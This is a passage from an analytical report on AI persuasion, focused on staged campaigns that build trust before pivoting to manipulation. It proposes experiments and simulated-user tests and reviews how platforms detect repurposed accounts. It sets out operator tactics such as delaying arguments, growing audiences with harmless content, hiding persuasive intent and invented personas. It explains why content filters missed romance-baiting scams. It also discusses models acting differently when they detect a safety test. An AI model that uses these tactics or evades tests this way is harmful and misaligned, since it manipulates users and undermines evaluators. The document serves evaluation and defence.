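Chen and colleagues also reused the information prompt from the British experiments and found no overall benefit. It seemed to help Claude and Grok, but it cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 to 11.0 percentage points. Packing a conversation with facts therefore does not reliably make every model more persuasive.

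These figures look larger than the British ones partly because Chen and colleagues counted how many people ended up on the AI's side, while the British experiments averaged ratings on a 100-point scale. Someone who moves from 45 to 55 raises their rating by 10 points but counts as a full convert on a yes-or-no measure. The 21-percentage-point shift that Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla found after one open conversation in their eight-week experiment was also on a yes-or-no item, so it isn't directly comparable with the 12.9 points in the June 2026 study.

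Chen and colleagues measured opinions only straight after the conversation, when the effect is probably at its largest.

### How long the effects last

All participants in the June study were invited back in September 2026. In the opinion experiments, 2,782 people answered again after 5 to 10 months (median 10). Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4 points, too small to distinguish from zero. People in the donation experiment received a new £1 about four and a half months later, and the earlier conversation had no detectable effect on how much of it they gave.

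More of the persuasive effect remains after shorter delays. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of it remained after a month. Linch describes a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, and the reduction persisted two months later.

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, report effects that had not faded after two weeks. Fifty-three young adults recruited through the University of Hong Kong rated how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who does poor work, on a nine-point scale. Each person then discussed four of the cases with a chatbot that was secretly trying to change their rating, and four with one that kept to neutral subjects. After 14 to 16 days, 47 people rated the cases again. Where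 the chatbot had argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 after the conversation and to 6.8 at the follow-up. Where it had argued for strictness, which it did with only 26 of these people, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7.

Teng and colleagues say that the effect grew over the two weeks, but neither of the later changes was statistically significant, so it is safer to say that it lasted. The chatbot also argued for leniency when a rating was above the midpoint and for strictness when it was below. Extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle on a second try anyway, which could explain some of the shift. The neutral conversations are a poor check on this because their cases started near the middle on average. Teng and colleagues say that further analyses ruled the drift out, but the sample is small, and I would give the effect's durability less weight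 than the ten-month result.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with a model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The model argued either for or against the theory. It could raise belief as well as lower it, but a later correction reversed the increase. An operator may therefore lose any gains early if someone the target trusts objects.

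Because persuasive effects fade, an operator with a deadline has a reason to wait even if waiting builds no trust. If an argument made in January has lost most of its effect by a November election, the operator loses little by posting only harmless content until the autumn. Repeated arguments might sustain the effect, but the June 2026 study leaves that question to future research.

### What one session leaves out

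The persuaders in these experiments were strangers. The June 2026 study acknowledges that messages between people who already know each other can be unusually effective, and that AI's lead over strangers may not extend to persuaders whom the audience trusts. But an operator may not need to earn trust before arguing. In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, people whom the AI tried to convince of a conspiracy theory reported more trust in AI afterwards than people whom it tried to talk out of one. A misleading conversation can apparently build trust, but a test with only one conversation can't show how much that trust would help the AI persuade the same person in the next.

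Participants had also agreed to take part, usually for money. Hackenburg and colleagues let people leave after two turns with their full fee, but participants stayed for seven on average, so many evidently didn't mind the conversation. Still, people who sign up for surveys may be more willing to discuss politics with a chatbot than people who receive an unsolicited text message.

In most of these experiments, the AI argued openly for one side. Teng and colleagues hid the chatbot's aim, and their participants found the persuasive chatbot about as likeable and convincing as the neutral one. The researchers take this as a sign that people did not notice the influence, though the evidence is indirect.

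AI may be much more persuasive when it hides its aim and invents a persona. Linch compares two tests based on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. OpenAI had contractors rate arguments written by GPT-4o, and their ratings placed it around the 78th percentile of human arguments. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran accounts on the forum using the same model, and these reached the 98th percentile at changing users' minds. Some of the accounts claimed to belong to a rape victim or a trauma counsellor. The two percentiles measure different things, so the whole gap can't be attributed to the false identities, but a test that leaves out personas could underestimate how persuasive an unscrupulous operator can be.

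The tests also don't measure the effect of repeated contact. People could return for further sessions in the June 2026 study, but each session within an experiment covered a different issue. The follow-up after ten months extended the measurement period without extending people's contact with the AI. The donation request came straight after a conversation of about ten minutes, with no earlier contact in which the AI had asked for nothing. A model that was mediocre at arguing but very good at becoming part of someone's daily routine would score badly on all these tests.

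### Is attention the real obstacle?

Felix Simon, who studies the effects of AI on society at Oxford, thinks the experiments leave out the hardest part, which is getting someone's attention. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), he argues that being persuasive is comparatively easy. He cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning, once the price of reaching people is included. AI makes the arguing very cheap, but the total falls by only a quarter to a half because a campaign still has to find people who will listen.

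*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) goes further and argues that the effects found in experiments are missing from the real world. One campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections used chatbots to text voters, and only 1.7% of the voters replied. Of those, 10% to 20% stayed engaged for an hour or more. Out of 100,000 voters, that is 1,700 replies and at most 340 long conversations. Even if everyone who replied moved by 12.9 points, the average across all 100,000 would be about 0.2 points.

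Tadepalli's other evidence is weaker. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it on the Republican side, and polls then underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. But polls can be wrong for many reasons, and nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the advertisements. Advertisements also don't show how well AI persuades people in conversation. Tadepalli notes that none of the operations in OpenAI's first report rose above Category Two on the Breakout Scale, but some later ones did, and the scale doesn't measure persuasion.

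Staged campaigns try to overcome the obstacle that Simon describes. People who ignore a political text may still follow a page that posts pictures of log cabins, so the operator can build an audience before making a political argument. Half of the AI-picture pages that DiResta and Goldstein studied had more than 81,000 followers, which shows that harmless content can attract an audience.

Those followers might not listen to an argument. If 1.7% of 81,000 followers agreed to talk about politics, the operator would get about 1,400 conversations after months of posting pictures, the same number as from texting 81,000 strangers. The months of posting would be worthwhile only if followers were far more willing than strangers to talk. The chefs who wrote about the Israel–Hamas war lost engagement from their most loyal followers, which suggests that attention to one subject doesn't transfer easily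 to another. An operator could stick to posts instead of asking for conversations, but posts are the less persuasive format.

The personal form avoids more of the problem, because someone who enjoys talking to a persona every day is already having the kind of long conversation in which AI is most persuasive. But the WhatsApp study used volunteers, so it doesn't show how many strangers would start a conversation.

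Audience-building is therefore a plausible answer to Simon, at least for an operator who needs only a small number of people. It doesn't answer Tadepalli, who asks for evidence of an effect outside the laboratory. Keeping an audience may not be enough to persuade it. Users in the eight-week experiment had their own reasons to keep opening the chatbot, and its covert arguments still had almost no effect on average.

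### What developers and regulators test

Companies have mostly used even shorter tests. OpenAI's contractors rated single written arguments without talking to the model. Anthropic's 2024 test also used single written arguments, and Claude 3 did about as well as human writers. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the capabilities tracked in its Preparedness Framework, choosing to handle it through rules on political use and investigations of misuse. Those investigations can uncover a campaign that lasts for months, but only after it has begun.

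Google DeepMind came closer to testing the parts of a staged campaign. In its 2024 "charm offensive" test, an early Gemini model tried to build rapport with a person, who then rated the conversation. In a second test from the same set, the model helped someone learn about a topic while secretly trying to get them to do something risky, such as clicking a suspicious link. The second test put harmless help before a hidden request, as a staged campaign does, but both tests lasted only a single session. In September 2025, the company added harmful manipulation to the risks covered by its safety framework.

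The UK AI Security Institute has done the most to measure how much of the persuasive effect lasts after a conversation ends. Its large persuasion experiments included follow-ups after one month and up to ten months, but no second conversation in which the AI could build on the first. Hannah Rose Kirk's four-week companion trial included repeated contact but no attempt at political persuasion.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires companies that sign it to assess the risk of harmful manipulation. Its description of that risk mentions influence that people can't reasonably detect, over several turns of conversation. The code gives companies considerable freedom to choose their tests, and a ten-minute chat has several turns, so a company could test for this kind of influence without bringing the same person back another day.

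## How could a test measure trust-building that pays off later?

To test for a staged campaign, researchers would have to bring the same people back for weeks and compare them with people who had no earlier contact. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book with the help of either a search engine or an AI agent. They list the single session as a limitation and call for studies that track persuasion and trust over repeated interactions. The full experiment has only been proposed, but researchers have already tried most of its parts.

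### An adviser with a track record

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring whether trust built earlier makes people easier to persuade later. In its first experiment, 123 psychology students answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. In the first four conversations, the AI argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. Students learned the right answer after each conversation. In the fifth, for all groups, the AI argued against the student's own answer to a question the student had felt unsure about. It persuaded 95% of the students it had always told the truth, 80% of those it had misled half the time, and 61% of those it had always misled.

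With 24 students, the truthful AI then argued for a falsehood after four true answers, as the enemy does in Sobel's model. It convinced 23 of them.

An AI's good record made it more persuasive only when people learned the right answers. Without that feedback, an AI that had always been wrong persuaded people 48% of the time and one that had always been right persuaded them 38% of the time, but the difference was not reliable. This fits Sobel's model, in which the receiver finds out whether each report was true. Practical help that people can check, such as a recipe that turns out well, may therefore build more trust than weeks of pleasant chat. An experiment could include both to compare their effects.

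Jones and colleagues also found that people generally relied heavily on the AI from the start, and that their reliance fell when it made mistakes but did not rise when it was right. If so, a harmless phase may add little trust.

The experiment still differs considerably from a staged campaign. The AI argued for an answer from the first conversation, and all five conversations took about six minutes in total. Every group had some history with the AI by the fifth conversation, so none shows how an unfamiliar AI would have done with the same question. The early and late questions were also of the same kind, so the results can't show whether trust earned on one subject carries over to another.

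### Four groups and one difference

A fuller test would randomly assign people to one of two groups for four weeks. One group would chat with an AI persona for a few minutes every weekday about food, hobbies and everyday problems. The other would play word games for the same amount of time, so that both groups got equally used to the study and its payments. In a final conversation, an AI would argue for one side of an issue to half of each group and discuss something neutral with the other half. Everyone would then rate the issue from 0 to 100.

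The table shows invented average ratings, with higher numbers closer to the AI's side.

| | Persuasive attempt | Neutral talk | Effect of the attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four weeks of harmless contact | 61 | 51 | 10 |
| No earlier contact | 58 | 50 | 8 |

The quantity of interest is the extra effect of the attempt among people with earlier contact:

(61 − 51) − (58 − 50) = 2

Statisticians call this difference of differences an interaction. In this example, comparing only the two groups that heard the argument would give 3 points, but one of those points comes from the four weeks of chatting before it. The eight-week experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla included only the top row of this table.

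Researchers should wait until the four weeks are over before randomly assigning participants to a final conversation. That way, the persona can't prepare some people for an argument, and nobody can drop out because they expect one. All groups should have the final conversation in the same week, so that they have seen the same news. Software could search the earlier chats for any mention of the issue, because those chats are no longer harmless if the persona has already hinted at its view.

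The four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues shows that daily contact on this scale is feasible, and its data could provide a first look at the question. Its main results concern attachment, but about half of the participants discussed British policies with an AI that argued for them, and rated their support before and after each conversation. Researchers could check whether these conversations changed people's views more in the fourth week than in the first. This wouldn't test the effect of a harmless phase, because the AI argued from the first day. People also picked their topics from a menu, so their views on the fourth week's topics may have been harder to change.

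### The same friend or a new one

An extra 2 points could come from trust in the persona, or from people becoming more comfortable with chatbots in general after four weeks of daily chats. To separate these explanations, the test would give half of the people with earlier contact a final conversation with the persona they knew, and the other half one with a new persona that had a different name, manner and life story. The same model would run both personas and use the same arguments. If the extra effect disappears with the new persona, it came from the relationship. If it remains at 2 points, it came from general comfort with chatbots, and an operator could look for people who already talk to chatbots every day instead of building a relationship first.

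A familiar persona also has more information about the person, which it could use to choose its arguments. Researchers can remove this advantage by giving both personas the same notes on the earlier chats. Kirk and colleagues had a model write such notes so that their AI could remember people. The new persona would use its notes without mentioning them, because people would be alarmed if a stranger brought up details from their earlier chats, such as a sick dog.

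One persona may be more likeable than the other, so half of the participants could spend the four weeks with persona A and the other half with persona B. Each persona would then be familiar to half of them.

Disappointment is harder to deal with. People who have grown fond of A may resent B for replacing it, which would make A look more persuasive than it is. If B persuades people who have lost A less effectively than it persuades the group without earlier contact, disappointment is a likely reason. Telling everyone at the start that their chat partner may change should reduce it.

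### How many people would it take?

Researchers usually plan for 80% power at the 5% level. If the effect they are looking for is real, they have a four in five chance of detecting it, and if there is no effect, they have a one in twenty chance of a false alarm. For an interaction, the number of people needed in each of the four groups is

4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 − R²) / d²

d is the size of the interaction in standard deviations, and R² is the share of the variation in final ratings that people's earlier ratings explain. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% significance level and 80% power.

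An interaction of 0.1 SD is a sensible target. The open conversation in the eight-week experiment moved people by 0.36 SD, so a harmless phase that added 0.1 SD would strengthen an effect of that size by more than a quarter. The table gives the numbers per group.

| Comparison | Difference to detect | No baseline adjustment | Baseline explains 75% | To recruit, if a quarter then drop out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
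| Two-by-two interaction | 0.1 SD | 3,136 | 784 | 1,046 |
| Familiar persona against new one | 0.1 SD | 1,568 | 392 | 523 |
| Simple test of two groups | 0.034 SD | 13,564 | 3,391 | 4,522 |

Detecting the interaction takes twice as many people per group as a simple comparison, because the estimate combines the uncertainty of four averages instead of two. The last row shows how many people it would take to detect an effect as large as the one eight weeks of covert argument had.

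Baseline ratings greatly reduce the number of people a study needs, but they explain 75% of the variation only if the early and late ratings correlate at about 0.87. That correlation is plausible for firm views measured on the same day, but optimistic for ratings four weeks apart. If the baseline explained only half of the variation, each group would need 1,568 people. A second rating just before the final conversation would help, as long as researchers hid the question among a dozen others.

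Including the persona swap requires more participants. If researchers split each group with earlier contact in two, each half would have 392 people, just enough to compare the familiar persona with the new one among people who heard the argument. But the power to detect an extra effect for the familiar persona, measured against people without earlier contact, would fall to about 63%. Using six groups of 784 would solve this, but researchers would have to recruit about 6,300 people. Kirk and colleagues paid their participants £12 an hour. At that rate, 20 sessions of seven and a half minutes would cost £30 a person, or about £190,000 for everyone, not counting surveys or bonuses.

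An interaction estimate near zero from such a study would still rule out a large benefit from waiting, because the 95% interval would extend about 0.07 SD either way.

### What to measure

A test of trust-building should use issues on which people can be persuaded, because trust can't add to the effect of an argument that has none. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) selected 60 British policy positions on which AI had already proved persuasive. The same selection would suit a test of trust-building, as long as the arguments alone didn't move people so far that there was no room for an extra effect.

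The test should measure behaviour as well as attitudes, since an operator may want a favour rather than agreement. At the end, everyone could get a small bonus and the chance to give some of it to a campaign on either side of the issue. Including the groups that never heard the argument would show how much people donate without it. This measure is less sensitive than an attitude rating. If about 30% of people donate to the AI's side, a test with 784 people per group could reliably detect an interaction only if it were about 9 percentage points or more.

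At the end of their trial, Kirk and colleagues let participants spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. The odds of doing so were about twice as high after a month of conversations as after a single conversation, although the researchers had not randomly assigned people to these groups. Giving up time to say goodbye is better evidence of attachment than a survey answer, but it doesn't show that someone would accept the AI's opinion.

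Researchers should measure trust in the persona before the final conversation, so that successful persuasion can't inflate the ratings. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) estimated statistically how much of an AI's influence came through people's trust in it, in a single session about a fictional budget. That method is weaker than the persona swap, because people who trust an AI more may also be easier to persuade for other reasons.

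Participants should also say whether they noticed an attempt to influence them, but only after every other question, so that the question doesn't put them on guard. The question should be about intent rather than errors, because whether people recognised the intent matters most for covert persuasion. Students in the first experiment by Jones and colleagues could tell that the consistently misleading AI was often wrong, but not why. On a seven-point scale, they rated the explanation that it had made mistakes 5.7 on average, and the explanation that it had instructions to mislead them 5.9.

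A follow-up a few weeks later could reveal a benefit that the first ratings miss. Most of the effect of a conversation with a stranger fades within months. If people remember a friend's argument for longer, an operator could benefit from a harmless phase even when the friend and the stranger are equally persuasive at first.

### How long to wait, and who keeps talking

Four weeks is an arbitrary length. Extra groups could have contact for one day or one week, starting later so that everyone finished together. The results would show whether trust keeps growing or levels off after a few days, which largely determines how long a patient operator should wait. *When AI Persuades* (2026), a study of AI explanations that were sometimes deliberately misleading, found that longer runs of correct explanations correlated with higher trust in the next task (0.32). This suggests that length may matter,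 but those runs were measured in tasks, not weeks. Each extra length adds at least two groups, one with the persuasion attempt and one without.

Real operators also have to keep people talking without paying them, and an experiment that pays people to chat every day can't show how hard that is. A second version could offer the persona and pay people only for answering surveys. This would show how many people keep talking and the average effect of offering the persona. The experiment on social media creators by Chmel and colleagues randomised payment in a similar way, giving some participants only recommendations and others money as well. If people who weren't paid to chat talked to the persona only a third as much as those who were, and the extra effect shrank in proportion, the experiment would need about nine times as many people per group to detect it. It would make sense to test first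 whether paid contact has any extra effect, then study voluntary use on a larger scale.

Dropout varies widely between studies. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, 91% of those who had at least one conversation stayed to the end, with no difference between the versions of the AI. Fixed pay, bonuses for each completed week and permission to miss one session a week may have helped. In the week-long WhatsApp study by Gressel and colleagues, 10 of 32 people withdrew because of the time it took or because they lost interest. In the study by Carrillo and colleagues, only 31% of the people who registered finished all four weekly debates.

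In this experiment, dropout is a result as well as the usual nuisance. A persona that persuades strongly but drives away two thirds of its contacts may be less useful to an operator than a less persuasive one that keeps them. Researchers should report who left, when they left, and whether more people left the persona or the word games.

Researchers should also ask every participant for a final rating, including those who stopped chatting in the first week. Otherwise, as people drop out, the contact group would increasingly consist of people who like talking to AI, and its larger response to the argument could be due to who stayed rather than to the contact itself. When some ratings are missing, researchers can give more weight to people who resemble those who left, or calculate how much the result could change under extreme assumptions about the missing ratings. *AI out-persuades expert humans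 in text-based dialogue* used both methods for its follow-up.

### A cheaper first stage with simulated users

Before recruiting thousands of people, researchers could use simulations to test whether a model tends to build trust before it tries to steer a user's beliefs. Another language model would play a user who returns for 20 sessions and remembers the earlier ones, and whose trust in the AI rises or falls over time. The simulations could follow the design of *LH-Deception*, in which one AI agent works through a series of linked tasks while another supervises it, gives feedback and keeps an updated record of how much it trusts the first.

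Suppose the model's goal is to get the user to support a swimming pool rather than a library in a fictional town. Researchers could compare three versions:

- **Distant goal:** only the user's choice after session 20 counts.
- **Immediate goal:** the user's choice counts after every session.
- **No goal:** the model simply chats.

None of the instructions would mention waiting or building trust. The main measure would be the session in which the model first argues for the pool. The simulated user should also create openings, such as complaining in session 3 that there is nowhere to swim. If a model takes these openings when given the immediate goal, but lets them pass when given the distant goal and makes its request later, it is behaving as a patient manipulator would. The version with no goal shows how often a model lets such openings pass anyway.

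Another version of the test would keep the distant goal but tell the model that the user forgets everything between sessions. Friendliness in early sessions would then build no lasting trust, so a model that had been waiting in order to build trust would have no reason to wait. If it still waits until session 20, it may have read the goal as an instruction to act at the end.

About 200 runs of each version would be enough to detect a rise from 10% to 20% in how often the model waits until the last few sessions to steer the user. Each run should use a different simulated user, because 200 conversations with the same user would mostly show how the model treats that one character.

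This stage tests what a model does when given a goal, not whether rewards that arrive only after many sessions would teach it to wait.

### What simulated users can't show

A programmer's rules or another model's outputs determine how much a simulated user trusts the AI. Whether it helps to build trust before trying to persuade the user depends on whether the simulation makes trust grow with every friendly session. The simulation can therefore show how a model behaves when this strategy works, but not whether the strategy would work on real people.

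Current simulators also handle the passage of time poorly. *E2Sim* (Gong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes how hard it is to keep a simulated person's changing goals and interests consistent with what has happened to them. *UserArena* (2026) checks simulated shoppers against records of real ones, from single choices up to the results for a whole population, but leaves keeping their behaviour consistent across sessions to future work. Simulating a staged campaign requires that consistency, because a simulated user who forgets a friendship by session 12, or never gets bored of it, would give the model a false picture of what waiting achieves. A simulator would also need to reproduce how real users go on holiday, talk to their families and delete the app.

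The model may also detect that it is being tested. Twenty sessions within minutes, or a user who mentions swimming too conveniently, could reveal the simulation. A model that recognises a safety test might avoid manipulation it would use elsewhere, so the test would miss the danger. Or it might treat the conversation as a game in which manipulation harms nobody, so the test would overstate the danger. If the model never makes a request, researchers can't tell whether it is behaving well or just being cautious because it suspects a test. A request after a long wait is harder to explain as caution, but the model could still be treating the conversation as a game.

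Researchers could make the simulation more or less realistic and see whether the model's behaviour changes. They could also give a separate model a mix of real and simulated conversations and ask it to tell them apart. If it can do this easily, the tested model may be able to as well. The best check would compare the simulated sessions with the first sessions of the human experiment. If the same model with the same goal waits with simulated users but argues straight away with people, the simulation is a poor guide to its behaviour with people.

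### What the Zurich experiment got wrong

Experiments on hidden persuasion have to conceal something from participants, and this can go badly, as it did in the University of Zurich's study on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) describes the study's history and analyses its comments. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the Zurich researchers ran 34 AI accounts that posted more than 1,500 comments, without the consent of anyone on the forum. They used language models to infer people's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts, so that the replies could be tailored to them.

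The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the forum's users on 26 April. Reddit's chief legal officer called the researchers' actions "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts, the draft paper disappeared from public view, and the lead researcher received a formal warning. Jaidka and Ahmed found that in 43% of the comments, the AI claimed an identity or personal experience to support its argument.

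The best argument for a secret experiment is that it shows how people behave when they don't know they are being studied. Volunteers have agreed to talk and may be more cooperative or more suspicious than other people, which makes them less suitable for research on covert persuasion. But a secret experiment would do more harm if it built trust first, because people would confide in the persona for weeks. Participants in the four-week trial rated their comfort with sharing personal thoughts at 68 out of 100 on average, higher than any other sign of attachment. A secret study also can't screen out people in distress beforehand, and may not be able to reach everyone afterwards to tell them about the deception.

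### Workable safeguards

People can consent to a study without knowing everything about it. Jones and colleagues stated in their consent form that the study required some deception and that participants would get a full explanation at the end. A four-week trial could use similar wording and also disclose that the chat partner is an AI. Researchers would then conceal only that the AI might later try to change participants' minds. Such a trial would not test an AI that poses as a person, but it would avoid one of the deceptions that upset people most.

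Telling participants about the persuasive intent in advance would change what the experiment measures. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* found that disclosing this intent reduced persuasion on all 60 issues tested. A general warning given to every group four weeks earlier should interfere less. People who had 20 honest conversations may still forget the warning sooner than people who played word games, but the experiment should count that effect because an operator would benefit from it too.

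The test should use an issue on which changing people's minds does little harm. The fictional budget in *Personalized to Persuade* is very safe, since nobody will vote on it. But people have no earlier opinion of it, so a baseline rating can't predict their later answers well, and each group might need closer to 3,136 people than 784. A real but minor question, such as whether to stop changing the clocks twice a year, is a reasonable compromise. People already have views on it, and few would be harmed if those views changed for a few weeks.

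Randomising which side the AI takes would keep the experiment from pushing opinion one way overall. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) describes this precaution, but it doesn't protect the individuals whose views change. Instructing the model to make only accurate claims would protect them better, though it may make the model less persuasive. When Costello and colleagues gave a model that instruction, it became much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories.

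Tests that involve weeks of contact also need supervision. Gressel and colleagues screened volunteers for severe distress, kept the conversations free of links and media, set up alerts for worrying words and had people review the chats twice a day. They also set rules for stopping a conversation and referring someone for help. Participants in the four-week trial could end any session with a button marked "Report Harm", which they used only for technical problems.

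At the end of the study, researchers should explain what they concealed, present the other side of the issue, correct any false statement the AI made, and let participants delete their data. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) followed its experiments with a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz to check that participants had understood them. Participants may also need help when their friendship with the AI ends. Kirk and colleagues debriefed participants weekly, and at the end explained the research and offered resources on relationships with AI.

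Researchers can't measure how long persuasion lasts if they correct people's views immediately. If the issue is harmless, they could justify waiting two weeks, then collecting the follow-up ratings and explaining everything to participants on the same day. A third survey some weeks later could check whether the correction had worked. An effect on a vote or someone's health would be too serious to leave uncorrected for even two weeks, so researchers studying those subjects would have to give up the follow-up.

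## Can a staged campaign be caught before it turns?

Unlike researchers running an experiment, who know when the persuasion will begin, a platform looking at a friendly account doesn't know whether it will begin at all. Harmless posts reveal little about what will follow, so catching a campaign early usually depends on finding out who controls the account, what else they control, or what they have told an AI to do.

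### Why filters find nothing

Content filters typically check one message at a time for abuse, threats or obvious fraud. In the harmless phase, every message passes because it is harmless.

Gressel and colleagues tested three popular filters on 250 romance-baiting conversations written by a language model. Experts on these scams reviewed 40% of the conversations. Each conversation covered a week of the Hook and the Line, the two stages before anyone asks for money, with 30 to 50 turns a day. The researchers counted a conversation as flagged if a filter reacted to even one message. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 2.0% of the conversations, Google's Perspective 1.6% and OpenAI's moderation tool 18.8%. Every flag was a mistake, such as treating an affectionate joke about someone's awkwardness as harassment, so the filters correctly detected none of the scams.

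Llama Guard did catch 97.6% of tax scams, which rely on urgent threats, so it can recognise an obvious scam. The other two caught no tax scams either, because their makers built them mainly to find abusive language. OpenAI's tool flagged only 0.4% of ordinary chats, but its flags may still be unreliable clues, because a week of conversation contained at least 210 turns and each could trigger a false alarm.

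A filter that read whole conversations would do better only if those conversations included the point where the campaign turns. Scam syndicates hand the victim to a senior operator for that stage, so the company whose model was used to befriend the victim might never see a request for money.

### When an account becomes somebody else

B. and colleagues list three warning signs of a pump-and-pivot: an account removes much of its old content, changes its appearance, or abruptly changes what it posts about.

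Elmas, Overdorf and Aberer (2020), in *Misleading Repurposing on Twitter*, looked for such accounts in an archive of 1% of all tweets from September 2011 to June 2020. The archive stored the user's profile with each tweet, so the researchers could compare an account before and after it changed its username. They counted a change as misleading if the account took on a new identity or purpose and hid its past. They labelled examples by hand, some from state-linked accounts that Twitter had exposed and some from accounts with at least 5,000 followers, then trained software to find more.

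Of 1,595 username changes labelled misleading, 32% involved deleting tweets, compared with 5% of 1,385 other username changes. The state-linked accounts had often been inactive before the change. Some accounts had gathered followers by promising to follow people back. One Saudi account did this while posting only Islamic quotations. It later deleted its old tweets, renamed itself @QtrGov and spread a false rumour of a coup in Qatar to about 90,000 followers. That sequence looks like a staged campaign, though nobody has shown that the same people ran the account throughout.

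On popular accounts, the best version of the software found 92.7% of the misleading changes, and 92.1% of its flags were correct. But it also flagged 37.4% of the innocent changes. The share of correct flags was high because misleading changes far outnumbered innocent ones in the test. If the two were equally common, about 29% of flags would be wrong. People find the task hard too. When two of the researchers compared before-and-after profiles of 1,000 popular accounts, they ended up unsure about 278 and disagreed about another 33.

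Elmas and colleagues then ran the software on 1.57 million popular accounts and flagged 106,548. By May 2022, Twitter had suspended 20.7% of the flagged accounts. Twitter's rules did not explicitly prohibit repurposing an account.

The method deliberately excludes the kind of pivot that matters most here, in which an account turns political but still appears to belong to the same person. Elmas and colleagues found 43 Russian troll accounts whose profiles changed in this way, starting out politically neutral and later declaring a political stance. They called this stealthy and potentially malicious, but labelled it innocent because the accounts had not taken on a new persona. These profiles are some of the better evidence that Russian operators did pivot, although a profile doesn't reliably show what an account posted each week.

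### Channels for sale

*Chameleon Channels* (Cuevas, Horta Ribeiro and Christin, 2025) examined the trade in YouTube channels by comparing two snapshots of about 1.4 million channels, taken roughly three months apart. About 0.25% had taken on an unrelated identity. A language model identified these channels. Among channels that had changed their handle (YouTube's equivalent of a username), it had a false-positive rate of 4.9% and a false-negative rate of 3.8%. At those rates, about one in eleven of the channels it flagged would be a mistake.

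They also tracked 4,641 channels listed on Fameswap, a marketplace for social media accounts. During the five-month study, 1,024 of them changed identity, and 53% of these later posted ideological or financial material that YouTube's policies cover. But political content was only slightly more common on the repurposed channels than on ordinary ones, at about 22% against 19%. Cryptocurrency content was much more common, at 12% against 1%.

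Repurposed channels generally kept gaining subscribers, and YouTube removed them no more often than other channels on the marketplace. The median channel changed its name about a month after its owner listed it for sale. A platform that watched the listings could have some warning before the new owner used the audience, but it would not find operators that grow their own audiences this way.

### Looking for the network

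Most of these signs appear only as an account turns, but links between accounts can appear much earlier. B. and colleagues suggest comparing the software that accounts use to post, because an operator running dozens of personas may use a program that few other people have. Shared software is weak evidence when the program is popular, since unrelated bloggers may use the same scheduling service. Timing can also help. The IRA's trolls moved from replying to strangers to amplifying them in much the same order, which would be odd for thousands of independent people.

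Network evidence can identify suspicious accounts before they post about politics. Nitzberg (2026), in *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging*, reports that X found about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, of which only 200 were posting in ways that could manipulate the American debate on AI and energy. Some of the others may have been held in reserve for a later topic, but many could have been ordinary spam.

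Takedowns are a poor measure of early detection. According to *X suspends 13,000 accounts linked to alleged foreign influence operations* (Sunil, 2026), X suspended 13,000 accounts allegedly linked to Iran, China and Russia before the November 2026 midterms. That total doesn't show how many accounts the company caught while they were still harmless.

### Can the target notice?

People sometimes notice a crude pivot. In 2022 a Paraguayan account about vaccination sites, with more than 22,000 followers, became an account for a faction of the ruling party. Cuevas and colleagues report that users complained and the owners removed the account within days.

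Subtle steering is much harder to spot. Salvi and colleagues had people choose an e-book with a search engine or an AI agent, and secretly designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Their detection score was the share of the books they named that really were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias.

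| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine listing sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| AI listing sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| AI told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| AI told to promote them and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Hiding the persuasion made it weaker, but people still chose sponsored books nearly twice as often as with the search engine. Only 14.6% of people in the hidden-persuasion group reported any bias. Those who noticed something were usually right about which books the AI had pushed. The AI's success was most closely linked to how it treated the alternatives, which it described flatly or with caveats. To catch that, a shopper would have to notice a lack of enthusiasm for books they had never heard of.

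People shown the labels chose sponsored books 5.7 percentage points less often, but the difference could be due to chance. Based on the published standard errors, the true effect could range from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of 1. This group's detection score is also strangely low, given that they could see the labels. Some may have thought that a book marked as sponsored didn't count as bias.

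These shoppers met the AI once, and it was steering them from the start. A staged campaign begins with a harmless phase, when even a very alert person has no steering to notice. The volunteers who chatted with an AI on WhatsApp for a week sometimes had doubts, but mostly explained them away.

### Showing where an account is and what it used to be

In November 2025, X began showing the country or region each account appears to operate from and how many times it has changed its username. The location can expose a false persona in its first week, before there is any pivot for a notice to report.

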